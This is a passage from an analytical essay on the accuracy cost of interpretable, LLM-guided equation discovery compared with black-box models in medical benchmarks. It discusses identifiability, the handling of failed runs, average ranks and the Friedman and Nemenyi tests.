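Real patients differ in their constants, unlike the benchmark's simulated tumours. Pharmacologists usually handle this with a population model, in which all patients share one equation but each has personal constants drawn from a common distribution. *APOD* (Ferrara, Soucail et al., 2026) automates the search for such models. A language model proposes equations, and standard software estimates their constants. The language model then receives a summary of how well each equation fits and whether the data can determine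 its constants, assesses whether the equation makes biological sense, and proposes a better one.

They first simulated sparse, noisy measurements from ten drug models and five laws of tumour growth, and ran APOD ten times on each dataset. It found the correct form of the equation in 94% of the drug runs and 100% of the tumour runs. An established tool that searches a fixed library did so in 98% and 80%. Both tools did worse at identifying which constants differ between patients, which APOD got right in 70% of all runs and the library tool in 68%. A typical APOD run took about four minutes and cost 25 cents.

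These rates are impressive because the simulated data had noise and differences between patients, which the benchmark's tumour data lack. But the correct answers were textbook laws such as exponential, logistic and Gompertz growth. A language model asked to "build a model of tumor growth evolution" will propose those laws before it receives any data. The first round already contained the correct form in 67% of runs, and later rounds corrected 44 of the 49 wrong starts. This correction rate is better evidence than the overall score that the method learns from data. Results also depended on the language model. Three other large models found the correct form in 67% to 89% of runs, and three small ones in 16% to 40%.

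In one experiment on simulated datasets, the researchers removed the reasoning and kept whichever equation had the best fit score, with a penalty for extra constants. The share of correct equations fell from 96% to 88%, even though a correct equation was available for these datasets.

Ferrara and colleagues then turned to real measurements. For untreated tumours in 66 mice, the search returned

dV/dt = λ V [ln(K/V)]^γ

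with γ estimated at 0.60. The benchmark's Gompertz law is the special case γ = 1. With any other γ the logarithm no longer splits into separate terms, so K and γ both become inner constants, which the standard version of IGSR cannot fit. Mouse tumours are not human lung cancer, but the result suggests how much the benchmark owes to its choice of growth law.

The most clinically relevant test concerned a radioactive drug for neuroendocrine tumours that can lower the number of platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding. The search produced a model from the data of 44 patients. The researchers then used it to predict the lowest platelet count that each of 19 patients treated later at the same centre would reach. They estimated each patient's personal constants using only the measurements from the first treatment cycle (a median of three). The predictions explained 84% of the variation between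 patients, with a typical error of 22 billion platelets per litre. Without the personal constants, the same equations explained 6%.

The 90% prediction intervals contained the true value for all 19 patients. If the intervals were the right width, this would happen about 13% of the time, so the intervals may be somewhat too wide, or the patients may have been easy to predict. The model also flagged 11 of the 12 patients whose count fell below 150 billion per litre, and correctly left five of the other seven unflagged.

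Those figures show that a readable model can be useful at the bedside, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using one, because Ferrara and colleagues compare their method with another equation search, not with a black box. My guess is that a network trained on 44 patients might well do worse.

*LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (Yang, Karakioulaki and colleagues, 2026) did include a black-box model, a neural differential equation similar to DyNODE. The paper's method, AgentODE, finds equations from group summary statistics, such as average curves and correlations, so hospitals do not have to share individual records. The paper reports root mean squared error averaged over the measured variables. The table also includes LLM-SR, which the researchers adapted to the task and gave access to every patient's data.

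| Data | AgentODE | LLM-SR | Neural differential equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drug and immune response | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.685 |
| Acute kidney injury, 353 admissions | 2.56 | 2.583 | 6.162 |
| Rare skin disease, 46 patients | 0.644 | 0.532 | 0.528 |

The equations were much more accurate than the network on the simulated data and on kidney injury, but equally or less accurate on the skin disease. The researchers measured the skin disease errors on the same 46 patients they used to build the models, because there were too few to hold any back. This favours a flexible model. LLM-SR had a similar advantage, since the researchers fitted its constants separately for each patient, and 16 patients had measurements at only two times. The network's error of 0.528 therefore measures how closely it can fit 231 observations, and its error on new patients might be quite different.

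Yang and colleagues conclude that prediction error alone is not enough to judge an equation on such data. LLM-SR's equations had a lower error than AgentODE's but contained relationships between the blood measurements that made little medical sense. The argument is reasonable, but medical plausibility is a weaker check than it appears, because a language model trained on the medical literature will tend to write equations that agree with it, whether or not the patient data do. An unexpected relationship may also occasionally be a discovery.

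### Two equations that fit equally well

Simulated data allow a cleaner test because the true equation is known. One of IGSR's example runs on tumours given both treatments produced the two equations described earlier, one containing 0.04776 V R and the other 0.02388 V R², where V is the tumour volume and R the dose in gray. Both fit to within rounding error. The program recorded the equation with R² as an improvement because its error was slightly smaller.

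The simulator calculates the fraction of the tumour that a dose kills as 0.0398 R + 0.00398 R². The table compares this formula with the two discovered versions.

| Dose (gray) | True fraction killed | 0.04776 R | 0.02388 R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0438 | 0.0478 | 0.0239 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 0.0955 | 0.0955 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.143 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 0.796 | 0.478 | 2.39 |

The three formulas agree at 0 and 2 gray, the only doses in the data. At 1 gray the discovered equation with R is 9% too high and the one with R² is 45% too low, so they differ by a factor of two. At 10 gray the R² version predicts that the tumour loses more than twice its volume in a day, which is impossible.

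The problem goes beyond these two equations. Any formula aR + bR² fits the data perfectly as long as it gives the right answer at 2 gray, which requires

2a + 4b = 0.09552

The effect at 1 gray is a + b = 0.04776 − b. Since b can be anything, the data are compatible with any effect at 1 gray. If b = 0.04776, for example, the effect would be zero.

Neither more patients nor a larger test set would help, because the test patients receive the same two doses. Measurements at a third dose would settle the matter, and so would outside knowledge. For example, Geng and colleagues set a/b to 10 gray. Substituting b = a/10 into the condition above gives a = 0.0398, the value used in the simulator.

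Saveliev and colleagues report that none of their 25 main runs selected the V R² term. They argue that its contribution is negligible because its weight is a tenth of the weight on V R. But the squared term accounts for a sixth of the effect at 2 gray. It disappears from the equation because R² equals 2R at doses of 0 and 2 gray, so V R can absorb it completely. The combined weight is 0.0398 + 2 × 0.00398 = 0.04776, exactly what IGSR found. When they count correctly recovered terms, they treat these equations as a full success, although the equations are wrong at every dose except 0 and 2 gray.

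The chemotherapy dose has the same ambiguity, since it is always 0 or 5. In 21 of the 25 runs, the equation correctly contained the dose. In the other four it contained the square of the dose, which fits just as well with a weight of 0.2. A doctor who used one of those four equations to plan a half dose would expect half as much drug in the blood as the patient would have.

A black box trained on these data would have no more information about other doses. Boosted trees can only split the doses somewhere between 0 and 2 gray, so they would treat 1 gray either as no dose or as a full one. The advantage of the equation is that a radiotherapist can see the R², recognise that low doses do not behave like that, and ask for data at other doses. But the reader has to know enough to object, because the test error would not reveal the problem.

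The same caution applies to the platelet model. Ferrara and colleagues used it to forecast the effect of giving one patient half the usual radioactivity from the second cycle onwards, and the predicted risk of a low platelet count fell from 94% to 59%. The forecast assumes that the drug's effect is proportional to its amount. If nearly all the patients received the standard activity, their data provide little evidence for that assumption, however well the model predicts their platelet counts. The researchers want a prospective trial before anyone relies on such forecasts.

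## Recording a method that could not run

In the benchmark by Saveliev and colleagues, three of the eleven equation methods have no score on the sixth dataset, which has 263 input features. SINDy and PySR could not finish, and the software for ICSR failed. How researchers record these missing scores, and whether they keep the dataset, can change how much accuracy readable models appear to lose.

The data cover about 48,000 sites in human cells where RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, pauses during copying, and a similar number of control sites where it does not. The target is the pause score, the number of sequencing reads at the site divided by the number in a window of 200 DNA letters around it. The score lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 at every control site. Most of the features describe the nearby DNA, using 205 yes-or-no columns to record whether the letter at each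 of 41 positions is A, C, G, T or unknown. The other features include the site's place in the gene, chemical marks on the proteins that package the DNA, and the structure of the RNA.

### The accuracy cost with 263 features

| Method | Kind | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | black-box | 0.00724 |
| Recurrent network | black-box | 0.00728 |
| XGBoost | black-box | 0.00758 |
| IGSR | equation | 0.0111 |
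| ICL | equation | 0.0119 |
| ZeroOptim | equation | 0.0130 |
| DyNODE | black-box | 0.0136 |
| *Always predict the average* | *baseline* | *about 0.0140* |
| LaSR | equation | 0.0172 |
| GPLearn | equation | 0.0204 |
| D3 | equation | 0.043 |
| LLM-SR | equation | 1.44 |
| ZeroShot | equation | 135,000 |
| SINDy, PySR, ICSR | equation | — |

The best equation has 53% more squared error than the Transformer, and their confidence intervals (±0.0004 and ±0.00003) are far apart. This is the clearest loss of accuracy in the study. It does not depend on a single black-box model, since the recurrent network and an untuned XGBoost did almost as well as the Transformer.

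The paper does not include the baseline row, but its figures are enough to calculate it. In a separate test, IGSR had an error of 0.0115 and explained 17.6% of the variation, so a model that always predicts the average would have an error of 0.0115 / (1 − 0.176), or 0.0140. Five of the eight equation methods that ran had a larger error than this.

In another experiment, Saveliev and colleagues gave XGBoost, which can combine terms flexibly, the six terms that IGSR had chosen. The normalised error fell only from 0.791 to 0.773, whereas XGBoost with all 263 features has a normalised error of about 0.54. This suggests that most of IGSR's accuracy loss comes from information that the six terms leave out, and very little from adding the terms up with fixed weights. Giving the language model a list of the 20 most important features lowered the error to 0.0103, which is still 42% above the Transformer's.

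The black boxes' lead might be smaller on genes they had not seen. The features include each gene's start and end coordinates, which together identify it, and the paper's description of the split does not include any grouping by gene. If sites from one gene are in both the training and the test data, a flexible model can learn that this gene has strong pauses, much as it could memorise individual patients in the warfarin data. Saveliev and colleagues tested their finished equations, but not the black boxes, on a second laboratory measurement of pausing, where IGSR explained 14.2% of the variation, down from 17.6%.

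The comparison also lacks an additive model, which probably would have handled 263 columns easily because it fits one curve at a time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression were the most accurate when the target was a quantity. The 53% is thus the loss from using a six-term equation, and a longer readable model might have lost less. The figure also comes from genomic data, and the experiment does not show how much an equation would lose on hospital records, which can have just as many columns.

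### Why formula searches struggle with many features

SINDy needs a column of numbers for every term in its library, and the library grows much faster than the number of features.

| Library | 4 features | 263 features |
|---|---|---|
| Products of up to two features | 15 terms | 34,980 terms |
| Products of up to three features | 35 terms | 3,101,560 terms |

For 60,000 sites, at eight bytes per number, the smaller library would need about 17 gigabytes and the larger one about 1,500. The biggest machine that Saveliev and colleagues list for fitting and evaluating equations has about 630 gigabytes of memory. SINDy would also have a numerical problem, because most of the features are 0 or 1. Their squares are therefore identical to them, and least squares has no unique way to divide a weight between two identical columns.

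Methods that build new features by combining old ones face the same growth. Saveliev and colleagues tried three such methods outside their main comparison. OpenFE generated 716,320 candidate features, about 21 for every pair of inputs, and did not finish within three hours. AutoFeat also ran out of time, and SyMANTIC ran out of memory on a machine with 496 gigabytes.

Genetic programming doesn't build a library, but it becomes much less likely to pick the right variables as the number of features grows. A formula with three variable slots can be filled in 64 ways with four features and in about 18 million ways with 263. GPLearn tries about 30,000 formulas per run, which covers only a tiny fraction of them.

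PySR exceeded the limit of three hours per seed on the genomic data, and Saveliev and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. That explanation seems incomplete, because PySR's settings fix roughly how many formulas it scores, and each formula uses only a few columns. On tumours with both treatments, where the number of rows is similar, PySR finished in under five minutes. LaSR, whose software includes the same version of PySR, finished on the genomic data, but it ran for five iterations while PySR was set to run for 40. A shorter PySR run might well have produced a score.

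IGSR avoids listing combinations. The language model reads the names and descriptions of the features and proposes a few terms, so the program has only about 11 terms to fit before each pruning step. Going from 10 features to all 263 made the runs only about 25% longer, and memory use stayed below three gigabytes. The prompts do grow, because they include a preview of the data. An average run used 1.68 million tokens on the genomic data, compared with 0.29 million on tumours with both treatments. Removing the preview and shortening the instructions cut the genomic runs to 0.14 million tokens, while the normalised error rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.854.

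This shortcut works only if the language model can guess which features matter. The model repeated terms more often on the genomic data, where only 38% of those it proposed at a typical step were distinct, compared with 68% on the tumour data. It would probably work well on hospital data with columns named "creatinine" or "age", but it would have little information to use if the column names were only code numbers.

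### Kinds of failure

*Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) summarises three technical reasons for failure given by Wünsch and colleagues (2024). A method may run out of memory and crash, exceed the time limit, or fail to complete its calculations, for instance because it does not converge. The review adds inadmissible results, such as a negative variance, and cases where a method that should select variables selects none.

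| Failure | Example | What it is mainly evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | PySR on 263 features | the budget and the settings |
| Memory | SyMANTIC on 263 features | how the method scales |
| Crash | ICSR on 263 features | the software |
| Non-convergence | a Cox model with near-duplicate columns | this version of the method on these data |
| Absurd output | ZeroShot on 263 features | the method itself |

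Time limits are partly arbitrary. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, compared ten methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death, on 49 datasets. They chose a limit of 15 hours per experiment after trial runs. A method that needs five hours would finish within that limit but not within the one Saveliev and colleagues set. A hospital that builds a model once and uses it for years could wait five hours, but researchers who repeat the work for 25 seeds and six datasets may not be able to.

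An evolutionary search such as PySR can also return a result when time runs out, because it keeps its best formulas as it runs. The researchers could have stopped it at three hours and scored the best formula, as a user in a hurry would do.

A crash may come from the software and have nothing to do with the statistical method. The 2024 review mentions a study in which the R and SAS versions of the same method had different rates of non-convergence. ICSR's failure looks like a software problem, since Saveliev and colleagues describe it as a failure of the implementation, though they do not explain what went wrong. Fixing it may be worth the effort, because ICSR produced the most accurate equation on the warfarin data.

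Non-convergence is often easy to fix. The Cox model, the standard readable model for survival data, multiplies a patient's risk by a factor for each feature. In the benchmark by Dening and colleagues, the plain Cox model failed when features were nearly duplicates of one another. CoxNet, which adds a penalty that keeps the weights small, was reliable even with many features. A reader who saw only the plain version's failure might wrongly conclude that readable models cannot handle such data.

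Absurd output is the easiest failure to miss because it still produces an error value that can be reported. A pause score lies between 0 and 1, so any prediction in that range has a squared error of at most 1. ZeroShot (135,000) and LLM-SR (1.44) have larger errors, so both must have made some predictions outside the range, and ZeroShot's were far outside it. Limiting the predictions to between 0 and 1 would have taken one line of code. The paper lists both as ordinary results, although ZeroShot's equations are worse than using no equation at all.

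### What to put in the empty cell

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reports that many benchmark papers do not say how they handled missing scores, and it found no guidance on the subject. Saveliev and colleagues are more open. They print a dash and note whether the time limit or the software was the cause. But a dash leaves the reader to guess how the method would have performed, and it makes any average over datasets harder to interpret.

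Dropping the genomic dataset instead would remove the study's only clear loss of accuracy. On the other five datasets the equations were more accurate than the black boxes or about level with them, so a reader would conclude that readable models lose no accuracy. The genomic dataset would be missing only because some of the readable methods could not run on it, while all the black boxes ran without trouble.

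Dropping datasets on which a method failed works better as a check than as the main analysis. Dening and colleagues based their main analysis on every successful run, then repeated it on only the datasets that all ten methods had completed, and their main findings did not change.

Researchers can also exclude difficult data before they start, which is harder to notice because it leaves no empty cells in the results table. Billa and colleagues started with a public collection of 450 datasets. Most interpretable methods cannot handle missing values, so they deleted every column with more than 30% of its values missing, then every row that still had a gap. If this removed more than half of the columns or rows, they discarded the dataset. They also left out classification problems with more than two outcomes, partly because some of the methods cannot handle them. These rules apply equally to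 every method, but hospital records usually have many missing values, so a comparison on complete tables leaves out one of the main difficulties of clinical prediction.

If the dataset stays in, researchers can fill the cell. The options look very different when applied to PySR on the genomic data:

| Rule | Score for PySR | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score of any method | 135,000 | level with ZeroShot, and ruins any average of errors |
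| Always predict the average | about 0.014 | ahead of five equation methods that ran |
| Best formula after three hours | needs a new run | shows what a user would get in that time |
| Search among 20 selected features | needs a new run | shows what a slightly different method would get |

Giving the worst score harshly penalizes a method that may only have needed another hour, though this distorts a ranking less than an average of errors. Scoring the method as if it had predicted the average is more realistic, because anyone would do at least that if the software failed. PySR would then beat GPLearn, which may seem unfair because GPLearn finished, but the same rule should apply to every method. If GPLearn's formula does worse on the validation data than predicting the average, a sensible user would not use it, and GPLearn should get 0.014 as well.

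The fallback has to suit the metric. For a model that predicts the risk of death, it would be the overall death rate, which has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every patient the same risk. In a survival study, it could be the Kaplan–Meier curve, the share of all patients still alive at each time. Dening and colleagues already use this curve as their baseline.

Choosing features first is a reasonable solution for hospital data with hundreds of columns. PySR has a built-in option that ranks the features with a random forest and searches only the best ones. The researcher must rank them on the training data alone, or information from the test patients will leak into the model. A ranking that scores each feature separately can also miss features that matter only in combination. For example, a T just after the pause site matters more when the site itself is a G. PySR with 20 chosen features is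 a different method from PySR with all 263, so it needs its own row in the table.

More running time is worthwhile if the error is still falling at the time limit. A graph of error against running time would show this and let readers who are willing to wait longer set their own limit.

### When only some runs fail

Often a method fails on a few seeds or cross-validation folds and works on the rest. The obvious solution is to average the successful runs, but this flatters a method that fails on the hard cases. Suppose a method finishes 20 of 25 runs with an average error of 0.0100, and a rival finishes all 25 with an average of 0.0105. The first method looks better. If its five failed runs get the error of the fallback, 0.014, its average becomes

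(20 × 0.0100 + 5 × 0.0140) / 25 = 0.0108

and the rival is ahead. The 2021 paper on over-optimism describes several such rules, including one that worsens a method's score in proportion to its share of failed runs. It also lists the worst possible value, the score of a random prediction and the average of the successful runs. Because several of these are defensible, researchers who choose after seeing the results can pick the one that favours their own method.

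Researchers can prevent this by deciding in advance how to handle failed runs. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) includes a protocol that excludes runs that do not converge, does not replace them, and reports the proportion that failed for each method. If more than 10% of the runs fail in one setting, the researchers may change the simulation, but they have to disclose it. If a method fails only at certain tuning values, they use a value at which it works, as an analyst with real data would.

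Excluding failed runs still has the weakness described above, but at least a reader who knows the proportion can allow for it.

Dening and colleagues treat partial failures more strictly, counting a method as failed on a dataset if even one of its five folds produced no result. Out of 490 combinations of method and dataset, 48 failed when they tuned for how well the models ranked patients, and 56 failed when they tuned for error in the predicted time, which takes longer to compute. Among the readable models, the plain Cox model had numerical errors and CoxKAN, a neural network that yields a formula, ran out of time. Among the black boxes, random survival forests and gradient boosting ran out of time, and two neural networks ran out of memory. In a chart of ranks by dataset size, a method that failed on a large dataset received the worst rank for that dataset.

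### Reporting failures in full

An overall success rate can hide the datasets on which a method fails, which matters to researchers whose own data resemble them. Ferrara and colleagues, whose APOD search finds equations for groups of patients, report the share of runs that found the correct equation for each of their 15 simulated datasets. The established library search found it in 92% of runs overall. It found four of the five tumour growth laws every time, but found the fifth, the generalised logistic, in none of its five runs. APOD with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 67% of runs, but this average includes eight datasets on which it always succeeded and three on which it never did.

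A method that returns a wrong equation has failed, even though it produces no error message. Nobody knows the true equation for patient records, so the closest substitute for checking against it is to count the runs that did worse than the fallback.

A full entry for PySR on the genomic data might look like the one below. The software, settings and time limit are the ones Saveliev and colleagues used, and the fallback score follows from their results. The other figures are invented to show the format.

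| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | PySR 0.19, 40 iterations, all 263 features |
| Time limit | 3 hours per run |
| Runs finished | 0 of 25 (invented) |
| Cause of failure | time limit, 25 runs (invented) |
| Error of the best formula after 3 hours | 0.0125 ± 0.0006 (invented) |
| Error if failed runs predict the average | 0.014 |
| Separate row: PySR with 20 features chosen on the training data | 0.0118 ± 0.0004, 25 of 25 runs finished (invented) |

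## Reading average ranks across datasets

Saveliev and colleagues summarize each equation method's results on six datasets as an average rank. IGSR averages 1.17, ICL 3.83 and ICSR 4.17. Lower is better, and a method with the smallest error on every dataset would score 1. Many readers will remember only this column of the table, so it matters how the researchers calculated it, particularly for ICSR, which had no score on the genomic data.

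### Why researchers rank the errors

An average error across datasets mostly reflects the datasets with the largest errors. IGSR's six errors average 0.099 and the recurrent network's average 0.131, but warfarin contributes about 96% of both figures because the other errors are all below 0.02. The averages therefore mostly compare the two models on about 38 blood samples. For PySR, the untreated tumours would dominate instead, with an error of 669.

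*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out the approach that much of machine learning now follows. Demšar argued that an average is meaningless when results on different datasets aren't comparable, and that one very poor result can outweigh decent results everywhere else. He made an exception for closely related problems, such as records of the same disease from several institutions. A researcher who tests two pneumonia models at ten hospitals can therefore reasonably average each model's ten AUROCs.

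For unrelated datasets, the researcher ranks the methods on each dataset separately and then averages the ranks:

rank = 1 + (methods with a smaller error) + ½ × (other methods with the same error)

average rank = sum of ranks / number of datasets

Multiplying every error on a dataset by a million leaves the ranks unchanged, so units no longer matter.

The ranks also don't reflect how far apart the methods' errors are. On tumours treated with chemotherapy, IGSR's error is 0.0013 and PySR's, the next smallest, is 0.12, about 92 times as large. On warfarin, ICSR's error is 0.497 and IGSR's is 0.565, a difference that could easily be chance. Both differences count as one place in the ranking. LLM-SR, D3 and GPLearn take three different ranks on the chemotherapy data, although their errors are 42.2, 45.0 and 46.8, with intervals of ±15 or more.

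In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) point out that a method can earn a good average rank by winning narrowly on many datasets, even if it loses badly on a few. Suppose an equation's AUROC is 0.001 below a network's at nine hospitals and 0.100 above it at a tenth. The network has the better average rank, 1.1 against 1.9, although the equation's average AUROC is 0.009 higher.

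### Rebuilding the published ranks

The ranks below are based on the test errors that Saveliev and colleagues report for their eleven equation methods. A dash marks a method that could not run.

| Method | Tumours, untreated | Chemo-therapy | Both treatments | COVID-19 | Genomic | Warfarin | Sum without dashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| ICL | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 23 |
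| ICSR | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | — | 1 | 16 |
| ZeroOptim | 3 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 33 |
| SINDy | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | — | 5 | 24 |
| PySR | 9 | 2 | 2 | 6 | — | 9 | 28 |
| LaSR | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 38 |
| LLM-SR | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| GPLearn | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 44 |
| D3 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| ZeroShot | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 63 |

Dividing the rank totals by six gives 7/6 = 1.17 for IGSR and 23/6 = 3.83 for ICL, which match the paper. The paper's averages also show that the dashes for ICSR and PySR were counted as rank 9. ICSR's five ranks add up to 16, but its average of 4.17 over six datasets requires a total of 25. PySR's ranks add up to 28, but its average of 6.17 requires 37.

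Eight methods ran on the genomic data, and ZeroShot ranked eighth with an error of 135,000. The three methods that failed share places 9, 10 and 11. The usual rule for ties would give each of them the average, 10, but Saveliev and colleagues appear to give tied methods the best of the places they share, which here is 9.

The same tie rule has a much larger effect in another of their tables, which ranks seven language-model methods by how often they recovered the correct equation on 128 problems from LLM-SRBench, a collection of equation-finding tasks. ICL never recovered one, yet its average rank is 1.35 out of seven. On most problems no method succeeded, so all seven tied and were ranked first. Under the usual rule, a seven-way tie gives every method a rank of 4, and the seven average ranks must add up to 28, but the published ones add up to 8.94.

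### Second place and the genomic dataset

IGSR comes first among the equation methods however the researchers treat the failures. Second place depends on the rule.

| Rule for the three failures | ICL | ICSR | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ninth, as in the paper | 23/6 = 3.83 | (16 + 9)/6 = 4.17 | ICL |
| Average of the shared places, 10 | 23/6 = 3.83 | (16 + 10)/6 = 4.33 | ICL |
| All last, 11 | 23/6 = 3.83 | (16 + 11)/6 = 4.50 | ICL |
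| Leave out the genomic dataset | 21/5 = 4.20 | 16/5 = 3.20 | ICSR |
| Failed methods predict the average | 23/6 = 3.83 | (16 + 5)/6 = 3.50 | ICSR |
| Failed methods, and any that did worse than the average, predict the average | 23/6 = 3.83 | (16 + 7.5)/6 = 3.92 | ICL |

In the fifth row, the failed methods get an error of 0.0140 and tie for places 4 to 6. In the last row, five methods that ran also fall back on the average, and eight methods tie for places 4 to 11.

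ICSR would have overtaken ICL for second place if it had ranked sixth or better on the genomic data. That required only an error below D3's 0.043, which is three times the error of predicting the average for every site, so even a useless equation would have been enough. ICSR missed second place because of a software failure, so the ranking provides little evidence about whether ICSR or ICL finds better equations.

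### Adding the black boxes

Saveliev and colleagues ranked only the equation methods, so their average ranks don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model. IGSR ranks first among them on the genomic data, although its error is 53% larger than the Transformer's. The next table ranks all fifteen methods together. The three methods that failed on the genomic data share places 13 to 15 there, so each gets a rank of 14.

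| Method | Tumours, untreated | Chemo-therapy | Both treatments | COVID-19 | Genomic | Warfarin | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11/6 = 1.83 |
| Recurrent network* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13/6 = 2.17 |
| XGBoost* | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 27/6 = 4.50 |
| Transformer* | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 28/6 = 4.67 |
| ICL | 5 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 39/6 = 6.50 |
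| ICSR | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 41/6 = 6.83 |
| ZeroOptim | 6 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 50/6 = 8.33 |
| SINDy | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 52/6 = 8.67 |
| PySR | 13 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 57/6 = 9.50 |
| LaSR | 12 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 59/6 = 9.83 |
| DyNODE* | 11 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 61/6 = 10.17 |
| LLM-SR | 9 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 62/6 = 10.33 |
| GPLearn | 8 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 65/6 = 10.83 |
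| D3 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 68/6 = 11.33 |
| ZeroShot | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 87/6 = 14.50 |

*Black box.

IGSR still comes first, but its lead over the next method shrinks from 2.67 places to 0.33. Moving one place on one of the six datasets changes a method's average rank by 1/6, or about 0.17, so IGSR leads the recurrent network by two places in total. Three of the four black-box models rank above every equation method except IGSR.

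The lead also depends on simulated data. Billa and colleagues removed synthetic datasets from their comparison of interpretable methods, partly because many come from exact physics equations and could favour models that can reproduce those equations. Under the same rule, Saveliev and colleagues would have kept only the genomic and warfarin data. IGSR ranks fourth and second on these, and the recurrent network ranks second and fourth, so both average 3.00.

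### The Friedman test

Even if all the methods were equally good, their average ranks would differ by chance. The Friedman test, which the economist Milton Friedman proposed in 1937, checks whether the spread is larger than chance would usually produce. For k methods and N datasets it calculates

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

where ΣR² is the sum of the squared average ranks. If the methods were equally good, every average rank would be close to (k + 1)/2 and χ² would be small.

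For the eleven equation methods, with the failures at rank 10, ΣR² is 454.4:

χ² = 72/132 × (454.4 − 396) = 31.9

If all eleven methods were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 18.3 only about 5% of the time, so we reject the hypothesis that they are equal. The threshold is approximate here, since Demšar advises using it only with more than ten datasets and more than five methods. Published tables give exact values for smaller studies.

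A significant Friedman test does not show which methods differ. IGSR is nearly always first and ZeroShot nearly always last. Ranking only the other nine gives χ² = 11.9, below the threshold of 15.5. This is only a rough check, because removing the extremes after seeing the results makes a difference harder to find. Still, the six datasets give no clear evidence that any of the nine is better than another, although their published average ranks run from 3.83 to 8.00.

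### The critical difference

After a significant Friedman test, researchers often use the Nemenyi test to compare every pair of methods. It calculates a critical difference, the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The multiplier q grows with the number of methods, because more pairs mean more chances of a false alarm. Demšar's table stops at ten methods, with q = 3.164, and for eleven the value is about 3.22. With six datasets,

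CD = 3.22 × √(132/36) = 6.2

The average ranks of eleven methods can differ by at most 10, and with only six datasets, a gap must cover much of that range to be significant. IGSR is significantly better than D3 (a gap of 6.83) and ZeroShot (9.33), and its gap with GPLearn is right at the critical difference. The gap between IGSR and ICL is 2.67, less than half the critical difference, even though IGSR had the smaller error on all six datasets. If the average ranks stayed the same, it would take 33 datasets for that gap to become significant.

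When a paper introduces a new method, only the ten comparisons between that method and its rivals are needed, not all 55 pairs. For that case Demšar recommends the Bonferroni–Dunn test, which is more sensitive because it uses the same formula with a smaller multiplier. For eleven methods the multiplier is about 2.81 and the critical difference is 5.4, so IGSR would also be significantly better than GPLearn and LLM-SR, but still not significantly better than ICL, ICSR, ZeroOptim, SINDy, PySR or LaSR.

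Many papers show these results in a critical difference diagram, which Demšar introduced. It places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that do not differ significantly with a thick bar. Methods joined by a bar may still differ in performance, though readers often take them to be equally good. Demšar warns against this reading with an example that compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. At the 10% significance level, the worst version differs significantly from the two best, but the remaining version does not differ significantly from any of them. It cannot belong to both groups, so the only correct conclusion is that there are too few data to tell which group it belongs to.

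With six datasets, almost no model tests as significantly worse than another, so finding that an interpretable model is "not significantly worse than the black box" is little evidence that the two are equally accurate.

### The verdict on two methods depends on the others

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue that researchers should stop using the Nemenyi test and other post-hoc tests based on mean ranks. Their main objection is that the result of comparing two methods depends on which other methods are in the study.

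They illustrate this with two invented methods, A and B, on 20 datasets. A is 50% accurate on the first ten and 80% accurate on the last ten, and B is the reverse. Neither is better overall, and a test of A against B alone finds no difference (p = 1, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good). They then add methods C, D and E.

| | First ten datasets | Last ten datasets | Average rank |
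|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, fifth | 80%, third | 4.0 |
| B | 80%, first | 50%, fourth | 2.5 |

On the first ten datasets, C, D and E all fall between B and A, so B ranks four places above A. On the last ten, none of them falls between the two, so A ranks only one place above B. B's average rank is therefore better by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so B is significantly better than A by the test, although neither method's accuracy has changed.

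The distortion can also hide a real difference. In another of their simulations, A is worse than B, and three other methods are far better than both. A direct comparison of A and B on 20 datasets detects the difference 94% of the time, while the mean-ranks test detects it 4.6% of the time. The extra methods raise the threshold for significance without adding information about A and B.

The same thing happens with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple probability model, on 54 datasets. They repeated the comparison with each possible pair of other methods from a set of five included in the ranking. The two versions differed significantly in seven of the ten comparisons.

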